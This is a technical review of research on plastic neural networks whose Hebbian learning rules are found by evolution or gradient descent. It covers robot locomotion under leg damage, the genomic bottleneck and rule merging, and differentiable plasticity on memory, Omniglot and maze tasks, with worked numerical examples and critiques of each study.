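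Two layers of image filters processed the pixels before they reached the plastic connections. Unlike those connections, the filters did not start with random weights. Evolution set their 1,362 weights directly, and they stayed fixed for the car's lifetime. In an additional experiment with random, unevolved filters, networks with most versions of the rule still learned to drive. This suggests that evolving the filters mattered little, although Najarro and Risi report these results only as training curves.

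New tracks are a mild test of generalization, because the same program generates the tracks for both evolution and testing. The second task used a body that was not part of the outer objective.

### Walking with a damaged leg

The simulated robot had four legs and eight motorized joints. Its network received 28 numbers describing its position and movement. Fitness was the distance it traveled along a fixed axis in 1,000 time steps, averaged over two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi kept a third body, with a damaged left front leg, for the test. These are the average distances over 100 lifetimes:

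| Body | Used in the outer objective | Plastic network | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | Yes | 1051 ± 113 | 1604 ± 171 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1019 ± 116 | 1431 ± 54 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 ± 95 | 68 ± 56 |

On the familiar bodies, the fixed-weight network walked 53% and 40% farther than the plastic network. On the unfamiliar body, the fixed-weight network hardly moved, while the plastic network covered a little under half its usual distance. Najarro and Risi suggest that the plastic robots may walk less far on familiar bodies because they need time to build up their weights, or because the larger search needs more generations.

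Najarro and Risi counted a body as "solved" if the robot moved steadily away from its starting point for at least 100 units, less than a tenth of what either network achieved on an intact body. By that standard, no fixed-weight network solved the unfamiliar body in any run. Some plastic networks did, but their results on it varied widely, and the table shows the best solutions from a single run. It is unclear whether one set of rules produced all three plastic results or whether they chose the best set for each body. If they chose a set for each body, they used the supposedly held-out test to select the rules. They give the number of evolutionary runs as three in one place and five in another. The ± figures cover variation across repeated lifetimes but not between runs.

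The fixed-weight network was also a weak baseline because it had no recurrent connections and therefore no memory. The comparison shows that a network with some form of memory can cope with damage that a network without memory cannot, but a recurrent network with fixed weights might have done as well as the plastic one.

### Later tests on other bodies

Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, repeated the leg test with more runs, using 15 random initializations for each plastic design. They evolved ABCD rules on three versions of a similar robot, one intact, one with a shortened right front leg and one with a shortened left front leg. They then tested the networks on two new versions, each with one rear leg shortened. Fixed-weight networks trained with PPO did significantly better on the three familiar bodies, but the plastic networks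 did better on the two new ones, the same trade-off that Najarro and Risi found. Because the fixed-weight networks were also trained by a different method, either the training method or the lack of plasticity could have caused the difference.

In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) added the comparison with a recurrent network that was missing in 2020. They evolved three kinds of network for a simulated six-legged robot: one with an ABCD rule at every synapse, a feedforward (non-recurrent) network with fixed weights, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is recurrent and also has fixed weights. The LSTM had about as many evolved parameters as the plastic network and did slightly better in simulation. The physical robot walked at about 7 cm per second with the fastest plastic network, but barely moved in 20 seconds with the feedforward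 network or the LSTM.

Memory alone therefore did not make the LSTM as robust as the plastic network, at least on this robot and with the three best solutions of each kind. Leung and colleagues suspect that the amount of changeable storage matters. Their plastic network could change 4,352 numbers during its lifetime and the LSTM only 120, so the LSTM may have overfitted to the simulator.

They also evolved a plastic network in simulation for a gecko-like robot walking on flat ground. The physical robot walked at about 12 cm per second on flat ground and 6 on uneven wooden blocks. Its speed was about 5 cm per second with the joints of one leg locked and about 4 with both front legs locked. They did not test any other kind of network on this robot, so it is unclear how much of its resilience came from plasticity.

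*FireFly-P* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of held-out condition, new goals, using a rule of the same four-term form in networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. The researchers evolved the rule on a simulated robot that had to walk in 8 directions, then tested it on 72 other directions. The plastic networks adapted faster and performed better overall than networks with directly trained weights, which often settled on poor or trivial behavior.

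### Settling and recovering within a lifetime

Najarro and Risi tested how quickly the walking robot's weights became useful by letting the rules run for a set number of steps, freezing the weights, and measuring how the robot did in the rest of its lifetime. The rules reached high-performing weights within 30 to 80 steps of a 1,000-step lifetime. Starting weights drawn from a different random distribution gave comparable results.

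In another test, they forced all the motor outputs to their maximum for 100 steps, which held the robot in place. It was walking well again about 50 steps after they released it. They also set a third of the weights to zero at a single moment. Performance dropped briefly, and ten steps later the pattern of weights had largely returned.

Evolution had selected the rules for their ability to build working weights from values close to zero, where every lifetime began. When the experimenters erased some of the weights, they returned part of the network roughly to that starting point, which makes its recovery less surprising. The damaged left leg was a harder test, because it changed the robot's movements and sensor readings in ways that had never counted toward a score.

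### Weights that settle and weights that cycle

Najarro and Risi expected the weights to move toward an attractor, a state or repeating cycle to which a system returns from many starting points. They plotted the weights over time along the three directions in which the weights varied most. The walking robot's weights followed a curve with a regular oscillation, while the car's weights spread widely through the space. With random coefficients in place of the evolved ones, neither network's weights showed any clear structure.

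If the weights oscillate, their changes may be part of the walking movement itself. Dittrich and colleagues examined this in a simulated two-legged runner whose weights they rescaled after each update. When the rules acted at every step, the weights and the motor signals oscillated at the same frequencies, about 4 and 8 times a second. When they paused the updates, the runner could no longer move. They conclude that, in this setting, evolution had tuned a joint rhythm of weights and body rather than producing a mechanism for learning to run.

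Altering the timing changed this. When the rules acted only at every fourth step and used activities averaged over ten steps, the weights changed sharply at first and then stayed nearly constant, and pausing the updates had little effect. This runner scored slightly higher, averaging 7,394 against 6,385. After it collided with a heavy pendulum, which it had not encountered during evolution, its weights changed briefly and then returned to almost the same values. In the leg-damage test, though, the weights kept cycling in every run, even with slower updates and more averaging.

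These findings do not fit easily with the 2020 result, in which the rules acted at every step and the robot still walked with frozen weights. The two studies used different robot bodies and treated the weights differently. Dittrich and colleagues describe the 2020 networks as normalized, but Najarro and Risi state that only the car's weights were. Without normalization, the walking robot's weights grew steadily and never settled into a cycle.

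Normalization may also explain part of the fixed-weight network's lead on familiar bodies. In the same running task, plastic networks scored nearly twice as much with normalization as without it. Without it, they averaged 3,370, about the same as fixed-weight networks of matching size evolved by the same method.

In the physical six-legged robot built by Leung and colleagues, such a cycle depended on sensory input. The robot's legs stayed still until its feet touched the ground. When the experimenters lifted the robot, both the stepping and the oscillation of the weights stopped.

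### Which parts of the rule are necessary

Najarro and Risi compared five versions of the rule on the car-driving task, from one with only the Hebbian coefficient A to the full formula. Networks learned to drive with every version except the one with A alone. Versions with more coefficients took longer to evolve.

The formula suggests a reason for the failure. Suppose a connection to an output neuron has A = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the sending neuron's activity is 0.8, and there are no other inputs. If the weight starts at 0.05, the output is about 0.04, and the Hebbian term raises the weight by 0.0016. If the weight starts at −0.05, the output is about −0.04, and the term lowers the weight by 0.0016. Reversing the signs of all the starting weights into a steering neuron reverses its output and every later Hebbian change for the same inputs. The random starting weights would then determine whether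 the car turns left or right at a given bend, and the rule could not correct a wrong turn.

The term D breaks this symmetry. With D = 0.02, it adds 0.002 to each change, so the changes become +0.0036 and +0.0004 and both weights rise. The term with B has a similar effect because it depends only on the sending neuron.

Najarro and Risi also tried evolving the starting weights together with the rules. This did not improve the walking robot's performance. For the car, two of three runs reached a score of at least 800, and the third got stuck below 100. They suggest that searching for both at once makes the problem harder. The result is also consistent with the short settling time, because if the rules overwrite the starting weights within 80 steps, good starting weights help for only a small part of a lifetime.

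### How the weights improve without a reward

Like the rules used in the 1996 robots, the ABCD rule has no term that measures success. Information about what works reached the networks through the evolved coefficients.

The coefficient D alone can determine much of the final pattern of weights. Suppose η times D is 0.02 for one connection and −0.01 for another, and all other coefficients are zero. If the weights start at 0.08 and −0.06, they reach 2.08 and −1.06 after 100 steps. If they start at −0.1 and 0.1, they reach 1.90 and −0.90. In both cases, the first weight ends up positive and the second negative, with the first about twice as large in magnitude. The final weights therefore depend mostly on the values of D in the genome and only slightly on the random start. Li and colleagues start all their weights at zero, so the differences between connections must come from the coefficients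 and the signals that reach the network.

A network that used only D would develop the same weights in every body. The other terms make the weights depend on activity, which depends on the sensors. Suppose a joint sensor averages 0.5 in an intact robot and 0.1 in a damaged one, and η times B is −0.02 for one of its connections. Over 50 steps, the B term lowers the weight by 0.5 in the first robot and by 0.1 in the second. The new weights change how the robot moves, which changes the sensor readings, which change the weights again. Evolution kept coefficients for which this loop led to walking in both of the bodies used to measure fitness.

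The walking robot's inputs also included information about its velocity, which is closely related to the distance used to measure its fitness. A rule could use this information in place of a reward signal, but Najarro and Risi did not test whether theirs did.

The same loop runs in a new body without any check on the result, which matters for what such agents can be said to pursue. When the left front leg was damaged, the readings still led some networks to weights that carried the robot forward. Others ended up with weights that did not, and their rules received no signal of the failure.

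## Whether fewer rules generalize better

Najarro and Risi's walking robot had 12,288 connections and 61,440 evolved coefficients, so its rules contained five times as many numbers as the weights they produced. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, asked whether such a network had learned to learn, or whether each rule just encoded the behavior of one connection. They suspected that the rules were mostly encoding behavior, and that a smaller set of rules shared among many connections would cope better with new conditions.

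### How a rule can store a weight

A set of rules can store one particular controller even when the weights start at random, because the constant D can by itself push them toward much the same pattern from any start. Rescaling the weights makes the match nearly exact. Suppose that only D acts, adding 0.02 to one weight and −0.01 to another at each step, and that the program then divides both weights by the larger of their absolute values, as Leung and colleagues do within each layer of their networks. From almost any starting values, the weights approach 1 and −0.5, which have the same ratio as the two constants. Another step changes these values to 1.02 and −0.51, and dividing by 1.02 restores them.

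Copying the weights of any trained fixed-weight network into the D coefficients would therefore produce a plastic network that rebuilds those weights, up to a scale factor in each layer, in every lifetime. The network would improve without learning anything about its body or surroundings. By using the other coefficients too, an evolved network can combine stored weights with real adaptation in any proportion.

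Palm and colleagues based their proposed remedy on biology. A genome holds several orders of magnitude less information than would be needed to list every connection in the brain, a limit known as the genomic bottleneck. Genes must therefore describe the brain through instructions that apply in many places, and such instructions may also work in more situations.

### Evolving the rules and their assignment together

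Palm and colleagues registered their plan in advance and began by replicating the 2020 results with new code. They then made five versions of each task, to evolve networks on four and test them on the fifth. The car drove with normal, doubled or halved road friction, or with a constant force pushing it to one side or the other. The walking robot was intact, had a damaged left or right front leg, or had rear or front legs that were 50% longer. The version with longer front legs was the held-out condition:

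| Network | Average distances on the four familiar bodies | Longer front legs |
|---|---|---|
| One Hebbian rule per connection | 741 to 1,102 | 364 ± 131 |
| LSTM (recurrent, fixed weights) | 806 to 1,374 | 314 ± 115 |
| Fixed weights, no recurrence | 839 to 1,891 | 202 ± 174 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over 100 samples, so they describe how much individual samples vary. If the samples are independent, the averages are about ten times more precise. The gap of 50 between the plastic network and the LSTM is then nearly three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to sampling chance. In any single lifetime, though, the advantage is small. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, the plastic network would walk farther than the LSTM in about 61% of random pairings, and farther than the network without recurrence in about 77%.

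These calculations apply only to the networks in the table. Evolution is random, and Palm and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between evolutionary runs. A second run could reverse the order, especially between the plastic network and the LSTM. The results are compatible with an advantage for plasticity on one new body, but they can't establish that plasticity generalizes better than recurrent memory. The car task showed no clear difference between the methods either, because all three networks also drove well in the version they had not encountered.

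The main experiment replaced the individual rules with a shared pool. For the walking robot, Palm and colleagues tried pools of 384, 192, 96 and 48 rules (one for every 32, 64, 128 or 256 connections), and also a single rule for the whole network. Larger pools needed too much computer memory. None of these networks learned to walk. On the intact body, their best average was 3 units, compared with 928 for the network with individual rules.

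The search had to find both the rules and which connections should use them. For each connection, the genome held one number per rule, and these numbers determined the probability of it using each rule. With 96 rules, this came to about 1.2 million numbers, roughly 19 times the number of coefficients in the original network. Palm and colleagues accepted the larger genome because they wanted to test the effect of having fewer rules, regardless of genome size.

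At first, every connection was about equally likely to get any rule. A rule might control a connection to a leg joint in one copy and a connection from an unrelated sensor in the next, so its score was little help in improving it. While the rules were poor, assigning them to different connections also helped little. Palm and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The estimated gradients for the assignments were about a hundred times smaller than those for the rules, and the assignment probabilities stayed nearly uniform.

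Smaller steps, a pool of only 16 rules and a wider range of starting coefficients did not help. Fixing the assignments at random helped somewhat, but the networks remained far behind the others. The largest reported gain came from Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. With Adam, the shared rules reached a distance of 555 ± 89 on the intact body, about 60% of what the individual rules achieved when they also had to work on three other bodies. The hypothesis about generalization remained untested, because results on a new body mean little until a network walks well on familiar ones.

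### Merging similar rules

Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided this problem. They began with a separate rule for each of the 12,288 connections, so every rule had a fixed place while it evolved. They then used a standard clustering method to group rules whose five coefficients were similar, replaced each group with a single rule, and continued evolution with the smaller set. Five rounds of merging, each halving the number of rules, left 384 rules with 1,920 coefficients in total.

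Evolution used only the standard body. Pedersen and Risi then tested the networks on 30 others whose legs had different lengths:

| Network | Score on the unfamiliar bodies |
|---|---|
| 12,288 rules, before merging | 2,173 ± 126 |
| 1,536 rules, after merging | 2,323 ± 90 |
| 384 rules, after merging | 2,267 ± 186 |
| 500 rules from the start, assigned at random | 1,931 ± 90 |
| Fixed weights | 2,095 ± 442 |
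| Fixed weights, evolved with noise in the inputs | 2,256 ± 226 |
| Smaller network with fixed weights | 923 ± 387 |

The best plastic networks scored about 7% higher than those with a rule for every connection. This difference is small compared with the spreads, and 1,536 stands out only because it did best on the test bodies themselves. A safer conclusion is that merging removed 97% of the coefficients without making the networks generalize worse.

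Adding noise to the inputs of a fixed-weight network worked about as well as reducing the rules to 384. Input noise is commonly used to keep a network from overfitting to its training conditions, and it requires neither plasticity nor a smaller genome. The smaller fixed-weight network did much worse than the full-sized one, so cutting parameters does not improve generalization by itself.

The way the rules were found also mattered. Merging ended with 384 rules. The largest pool that Palm and colleagues tried also had 384, in a network with the same number of connections, but that network could not walk even on the body used to evolve it. Starting with 500 randomly assigned rules worked, but less well than merging. Palm and colleagues suggest that the lottery ticket hypothesis may explain this. It holds that a large network is more likely to contain a small part that happens to start out trainable,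 so training a large network and then shrinking it can be easier than training a small one from scratch.

The total of 1,920 coefficients does not include the list that assigns a rule to each connection. Identifying one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so the list for 12,288 connections needs more than 100,000 bits. The coefficients, at 32 bits each, need about 61,000. The merged network therefore takes far fewer bits to describe than the original, but most of those bits record which rule each connection uses.

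With such a list, a few hundred rules can still store a controller. If the rules differ only in D, 384 of them can steer each connection toward any of 384 weights, and 16 can steer it toward any of 16. Merging rules limits how precisely they can specify each weight, but it doesn't force them to treat connections in different places alike. In the walking task, a version of the rule without D and the learning rate failed. This fits the idea that the constants store part of the solution, though removing both also makes the rule less flexible.

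### Describing many rules with few numbers

A short genome can also encode a different rule for every connection. Risi and Stanley (2010), in *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules*, gave each neuron a position on a plane. A small evolved network took the coordinates of two neurons and computed the starting weight, learning rate and coefficients A, B and C for the connection between them. Neighboring connections could therefore get similar rules without evolution discovering each one separately. In a more general version, the small network also received the two neurons' activities and the connection's current weight, and it computed every weight change during the agent's lifetime.

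They tested both on a T-shaped maze with a large reward in one arm and a small one in the other. The rewards switched places after 50 trials on average, and the agent had to remember where the large one was. The version that computed coefficients took 141 generations on average to solve the task and the more general version took 89, though the difference was not statistically significant. A version that computed only a starting weight and a learning rate for the plain Hebbian rule never solved it.

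A harder maze used four color values that, in ascending order, marked small, large, small and large rewards. No single threshold separates the large rewards from the small ones, and the agent's network had no intermediate neurons to combine several thresholds. Only the more general version solved this maze, in 19 of 20 runs. The form of a rule can therefore determine whether a network learns at all, however many variants of the rule it has. Risi and Stanley did not test whether the compact description helped in a held-out condition.

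In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021) attached the coefficients to neurons rather than to connections. They calculated A for each connection by multiplying one number from the sending neuron by another from the receiving neuron, and did the same for B, C and D. If 64 neurons feed another 64, this requires 512 numbers, compared with 16,384 if each connection has its own four coefficients.

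The agents had to find a goal in random mazes while seeing only the nearby squares. They had eight attempts at each maze and received their last action and reward as inputs. Wang and colleagues tested them on 2,048 new mazes of each size. Both designs had 5,120 quantities that changed during a lifetime, but the one with coefficients attached to neurons had 1,347 evolved parameters and the one with separate coefficients had 20,743. The design with fewer evolved parameters did best among the plastic designs with 64 neurons. Wang and colleagues also tried a single round of merging, which left the same number of parameters but did less well in the small and medium mazes.

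Wang and colleagues conclude that small rule sets help "but with boundaries". Networks with only 707 or 809 evolved parameters did clearly worse. In the small and medium mazes, a 16-neuron network with separate coefficients for every connection (2,119 evolved parameters) did very well. Using fewer neurons worked nearly as well there as sharing coefficients, which suggests that the number of evolved parameters mattered more than the sharing.

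The advantage of fewer rules may not come from generalization. Wang and colleagues drew new random mazes in every generation, so evolution could not fit the rules to a fixed set. They propose that larger sets of coefficients may be harder to optimize or may need more mazes to avoid overfitting, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

In *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, Tonelli and Mouret (2013) kept the plasticity rule constant and varied how the genome described the wiring. One genome listed neurons and connections individually. Another described groups of identical neurons and connected the groups as wholes, which produced repetitive wiring. The networks had to learn from rewards and punishments which of four levers to press for each of four lights. There are 256 ways to assign levers to lights, and during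 evolution they scored each network on only a few of them.

With only two assignments used during evolution, the genome with groups produced networks that learned about as many of the 256 as the individual listing did with six. With either genome, networks with more symmetrical wiring also tended to learn more assignments. The task is repetitive, since a circuit that can learn the right lever for one light can do the same for the others, so a genome that copies circuits extends the solution to cases that evolution did not score. Some symmetrical networks still learned poorly, and Tonelli and Mouret explain that the repetition can be in the wrong place. A shorter genome therefore helps when the patterns it repeats match those in the task.

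### The same rules in different networks

A stricter way to keep rules from storing a controller is to change the network in every lifetime. *Structurally Flexible Neural Networks* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2024) evolved 565 parameters that defined three types of neuron and three types of synapse. Each synapse was a small recurrent network that received the activities of the two neurons it connected and the latest reward. In every lifetime, the program randomly deleted half of the possible connections and gave the rest random weights, so the outer optimizer could not fit a rule to any one connection.

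The same parameters had to work in three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs, two possible actions), swinging up a two-jointed arm (six inputs, three actions) and driving an underpowered car out of a valley (two inputs, three actions). A lifetime consisted of eight episodes in one task, and later episodes counted more toward the score. The evolved networks improved over their lifetimes in all three tasks, even when the experimenters shuffled the order of the inputs and outputs. The order had stayed fixed during evolution.

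Networks with only one type of neuron and synapse made modest progress. They may have had too few evolved parameters, or the parts of the network may have needed different rules. Networks with several types but no deleted connections made no progress. Neurons with identical rules and inputs tend to become identical, and random deletions help keep them different.

How well rules generalize depends on more than their number. When Pedersen and colleagues evolved the same kind of network with the same wiring in every lifetime, it scored well with that wiring but much worse with new wiring or shuffled inputs and outputs. It had as many parameters as before, but evolution had adapted them to a single arrangement. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* reports that, across 50,000 networks grown by a simulated developmental process, the way plasticity interacted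 with a network's structure mattered more than the plasticity parameters alone.

All three control tasks had counted toward fitness, so these networks did not face a new task. Proroković (2026), in *Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation*, used gradient descent to train a shared mechanism on 12 tasks, such as telling five kinds of flower apart, and then tested it on four new ones. Each image passed through a grid of 64 cells, which exchanged signals and each kept a small memory. On the new tasks, one pass through 2,500 labeled images raised accuracy on unseen images from 20.0%, the chance level, to 48.2%. A similar network trained from scratch on each task with backpropagation reached 54.4%. The cells updated their memories with the delta rule, which had evolved in two of Chalmers's runs. Like his networks, they received the correct answers.

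The mechanism generalized even though it has 141,793 trained parameters, more than twice the 65,536 numbers they control in the cells' memories. Many of those parameters process the image, so the comparison with the walking robot is loose. Still, the ratio of trained parameters to the quantities they control, which first raised doubts about the robot, is not enough by itself to distinguish learning from storage.

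### What the number of rules leaves unexplained

Having few rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. Leung and colleagues also gave every connection its own rule, and their rules still carried over to a physical robot. The single shared rules that Chalmers evolved on one task did barely better than chance on others.

Limiting the number of rules can make the search easier and leave less room to encode details of particular connections. The variation that evolution encounters seems to matter more. Rules evolved with changing wiring worked in new wiring, while rules evolved with constant wiring did not, and Chalmers's rules became general only when they had to work for about ten tasks. Rules can also be general in one respect and specialized in another. Palm and colleagues varied the robot's body but always rewarded the same thing, and their networks had no access to the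 reward during a lifetime, so nothing in the experiment required the rules to work for a different goal.

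## Training plasticity by gradient descent

An evolution strategy must average many scores to estimate whether a coefficient should rise or fall. Gradient descent can compute this for every coefficient at once from a single lifetime, as long as the whole lifetime is differentiable. Miconi and colleagues used this idea in their 2018 method, differentiable plasticity, to train networks with more than two million parameters. Unlike the network in Najarro and Risi's walking robot, these networks begin each lifetime with trained weights.

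### A fixed part and a plastic part in every connection

Each connection has a trained weight w, a trained plasticity coefficient α and a Hebbian trace, written Hebb, which starts at zero in every lifetime. Together they determine how strongly the connection acts:

effective weight = w + α · Hebb

Only the trace changes during a lifetime. In the simpler version of the method, it follows this formula:

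Hebb ← (1 − η) · Hebb + η · pre · post

The rate η is a single number for the whole network, and gradient descent trains it along with w and α. A connection with α = 0 is an ordinary fixed connection, and one with w = 0 depends entirely on experience. Suppose a connection has w = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the network has η = 0.1, and the two activities are 1 and 0.8. The first update is then:

```
trace            = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08
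effective weight = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.08        = 0.24
```

The effective weight has risen from 0.20 to 0.24. If the activities stay the same, it keeps rising but levels off at 0.6, because the trace is a running average and cannot exceed 0.8. After 20 steps without activity, the trace has lost 88% of its value.

Oja's rule avoids this kind of forgetting, because a silent neuron's traces stay as they are. In some experiments, Miconi and colleagues used it to update the trace:

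Hebb ← Hebb + η · post · (pre − post · Hebb)

The trace stops growing when post · Hebb equals pre. With a presynaptic activity of 1 and a postsynaptic activity of 0.8, this happens when the trace reaches 1.25. Oja (1982) pointed out that the subtracted term grows with the neuron's response, so the same growing response that would drive a plain Hebbian weight upward also restrains it. Oja's rule sets a fixed limit on the sum of a neuron's squared weights, but this limit does not carry over exactly to differentiable plasticity, where w and α also affect the output.

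### How the error reaches w, α and η

At the first step of a lifetime, α has no effect because the trace is zero. It matters later, when earlier activity has left a trace. To follow the error back through one weight change, suppose that the neuron's other inputs contribute 0.6 to its sum, and ignore the squeezing curve. The first output is then 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, as in the example above. If the same inputs return at the second step, and only this one connection is plastic, the output is:

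y₂ = 0.6 + w + αη(w + 0.6) = 0.84

The weight w appears twice, once because it acts directly and once because it helped produce the first output, which went into the trace. The effects of small changes in the three parameters are:

```
change in y2 per unit of w = 1 + αη      = 1.05
change in y2 per unit of α = η(w + 0.6)  = 0.08
change in y2 per unit of η = α(w + 0.6)  = 0.40
```

If the correct output is 1, the squared error is 0.0256, and a small increase in y₂ reduces this error by 0.32 times the increase. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore raises w by 0.0336, α by 0.0026 and η by 0.0128. In the next lifetime with the same inputs, the second output is about 0.88.

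Miconi (2016), in *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, worked out the general case for a neuron with many plastic inputs. Leaving out the squeezing curve again, the effect of weight k on the output at time t is:

∂y(t)/∂wₖ = xₖ(t) + Σₗ αₗ xₗ(t) · ∂Hebbₗ(t)/∂wₖ

The first term is the direct effect of the weight. The sum covers all the neuron's inputs because changing one weight alters the output, which enters the trace of every incoming connection. Each trace also depends on earlier outputs, so the gradient at one moment depends on the gradients at all earlier moments.

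By 2018, standard software could do this calculation automatically. In *Differentiable programming and its applications to dynamical systems*, Hernández and Amigó (2019) explain that such a program records each operation as it runs, then works backward through the record. One backward pass gives the effect of every parameter on a single final error, however many parameters there are. However, the record grows with the length of the lifetime. The 2018 memory and maze experiments had lifetimes of roughly 200 to 250 steps, whereas Miconi later chose evolution for lifetimes of 20,000 steps.

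### Recalling patterns and pictures

Miconi and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In each one, some facts changed from lifetime to lifetime, so the network had to learn them anew, while others stayed the same and could become part of the trained parameters:

| Task | New in each lifetime | The same in every lifetime | Did the test use items absent from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary patterns | Five random patterns | Number and length of the patterns, and the share blanked out | Yes, because every pattern is newly drawn |
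| Natural images | Three photographs | Image size, with the top or bottom half always missing | Yes |
| Handwritten characters | Five characters | Number of characters, and one labeled example of each | Yes |
| Maze | Location of the reward | Walls, possible moves and size of the reward | No |

In the binary task, a recurrent network received five patterns of 1,000 elements, each 1 or −1. Every pattern appeared three times, for ten steps each time. The network then received one of the five with half of its elements blanked out and had to restore them. After about 200 training lifetimes, fewer than 1% of the elements in its output had the wrong sign. Guessing the blanked elements at random would have produced about 25% errors, since the input supplied the other half. Hand-designed Hebbian networks have been able to do this since 1982, so the experiment tested whether gradient descent could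 find a known solution.

Miconi and colleagues could not get a network without plasticity to solve this version of the task. They simplified it to two patterns of 50 elements, shown for three steps at a time, and gave the non-plastic networks 2,000 extra neurons for storage. A simple recurrent network still failed, and an LSTM solved the task imperfectly after about 500,000 lifetimes. A plastic network with 51 neurons brought the mean error below 0.01 within 2,000 lifetimes, about 250 times faster than the LSTM.

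The plastic network was also much smaller, with about 5,200 trained parameters, whereas a standard LSTM with 2,050 neurons has about 17 million recurrent weights. However, the factor of 250 is a poor guide to other tasks, because this task suits Hebbian traces unusually well. The traces store which elements tend to have the same sign, which is the information needed to complete a pattern.

For the image task, Miconi and colleagues used grayscale photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The trained network could reconstruct the missing halves of photographs it had not seen in training, which they illustrate with sample pictures. Connections between neighboring pixels had high positive plasticity coefficients, which fits the tendency of neighboring pixels in photographs to be similar. Connections from pixels near the middle of the image to the rest of their own half had large negative coefficients.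 Miconi and colleagues suggest that these erase activity left over from earlier pictures.

If this explanation is right, the mechanism works because the missing part is always the top or the bottom half. The coefficients would then encode the form of the test as well as a general ability to memorize. A picture with its left half missing would be a stricter test than a new picture with its top half missing.

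### Learning a character from one example

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various writing systems, with 20 drawings of each. In each lifetime, the network saw one drawing of each of five characters, and each drawing came with its own label from 1 to 5. The network then had to label a new drawing of one of them. Miconi and colleagues trained their networks on 1,523 characters and tested them on the other 100.

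Four layers of image filters turned each drawing into 64 numbers. The filters had trained weights and no plasticity. Only the 320 connections from these numbers to the five outputs were plastic, and their traces followed Oja's rule. When an example appeared, its label activated the correct output, so the traces linked the features of that drawing to the label. A new drawing with similar features then tended to activate the same output. Other methods of the time used filters of the same design but handled the examples differently:

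| Method | What it does with the five examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Networks | Stores them in an external memory | 82.8% |
| Prototypical Networks | Compares the new drawing with an average for each character | 97.4% |
| Matching Networks | Compares the new drawing with each example | 98.1% |
| Differentiable plasticity | Stores them in Hebbian traces | 98.3% ± 0.8 |
| Memory Module | Stores them in a memory module | 98.4% |
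| MAML | Adjusts the network's weights with a few steps of gradient descent | 98.7% ± 0.4 |
| SNAIL | Passes them through an additional trained network | 99.07% ± 0.16 |

Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the plastic network runs from 97.5% to 99.1%, so its accuracy is not clearly different from that of most competing methods. The network's main advantage was simplicity, since plasticity added only 320 parameters to a total of about 111,000. Much of its ability probably comes from the trained filters, because Matching Networks did almost as well with the same filter design and no plasticity.

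### A maze with a hidden reward

The maze has 81 squares, 16 of which are walls arranged in a regular grid. In each lifetime, the program hides a reward on one of the 65 open squares. An agent that enters this square receives 10 points and reappears at a random place, so it can collect the reward many times in 250 steps if it learns where to go. It loses 0.1 points when it walks into a wall. The agent senses only the three-by-three block of squares around it and the reward from the previous step.

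An agent goes either left or right, so its moves are not smooth functions of its weights. Miconi and colleagues therefore used advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. The network outputs a probability for each move, and the program draws a move at random from these probabilities. The method also trains an estimate of future reward, and makes moves more probable if they led to more reward than expected and less probable if they led to less. The probabilities change smoothly with w, α and η, so the gradient can pass back through the weight changes.

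The experiment compared three kinds of recurrent network with 200 neurons each, running each kind 15 times. Networks with a separate α for every connection collected much more reward than networks without plasticity, which settled on a poorer strategy. Plastic networks with one trained α for all connections also stopped improving at a low score. Separate α values also worked better than a shared one in the image task.

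These results are consistent with those of Pedersen and Risi, whose robot still walked well after they had merged its rules into 384. A single α is a much tighter limit than 384 rules because it makes every connection equally plastic, so a network cannot keep some connections fixed while others learn.

The maze experiment compared plastic networks with simple non-plastic recurrent networks, and an LSTM might have done better than the latter. The experiment also didn't test agents on held-out conditions. During training, the reward could be on any of the 65 open squares, so the outer optimizer had almost certainly scored agents on all of them. The agents quickly learned where the reward was, but always in the same maze and with the same kind of reward.

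### What the trained weights contribute

In differentiable plasticity, researchers fix the form of the learning rule in advance, and gradient descent trains the starting weights together with the plasticity. The outer optimizer therefore sets more than a learning rule, and the network can start with much of its skill already in place. This matters for any comparison with animals whose values supposedly come from learning.

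In small networks that Miconi trained in 2016, the fixed weights and the plastic traces stored different information. In each lifetime of one task, the network received two random eight-element patterns, each shown once with a label, and was then tested on whether it could supply the labels. After training, the connections that carried the labels had strong fixed weights, while those that carried the patterns typically had a fixed weight of zero and strong plasticity. The weights w stored the meaning of the labels, which never changed, and the traces stored the patterns, which changed in every lifetime.

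In a harder version, Miconi swapped the two labels halfway through each lifetime. All the networks that learned this task had negative plasticity coefficients (α) on the connections from the patterns, and networks could not learn it when he allowed only positive ones. With a negative α, a trace gradually weakens itself. Suppose a label drives a neuron's output to 1 while one of its inputs is also 1, which leaves a positive trace. When the pattern returns without its label, the negative α turns this trace into a negative effective weight. The output becomes negative, so the product of input and output is also negative and lowers the trace. By the time the labels swap, the old trace is so weak that a single new example can reverse it. The trained α therefore controls how long an association lasts as well as how strongly it affects the output.

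When gradient descent trains both the initial weights and the learning rule, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the rule. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2022) make this objection to earlier work, including Miconi's, in *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*. They instead used gradient descent to tune a single rule shared by all connections, and started every lifetime with new random weights.

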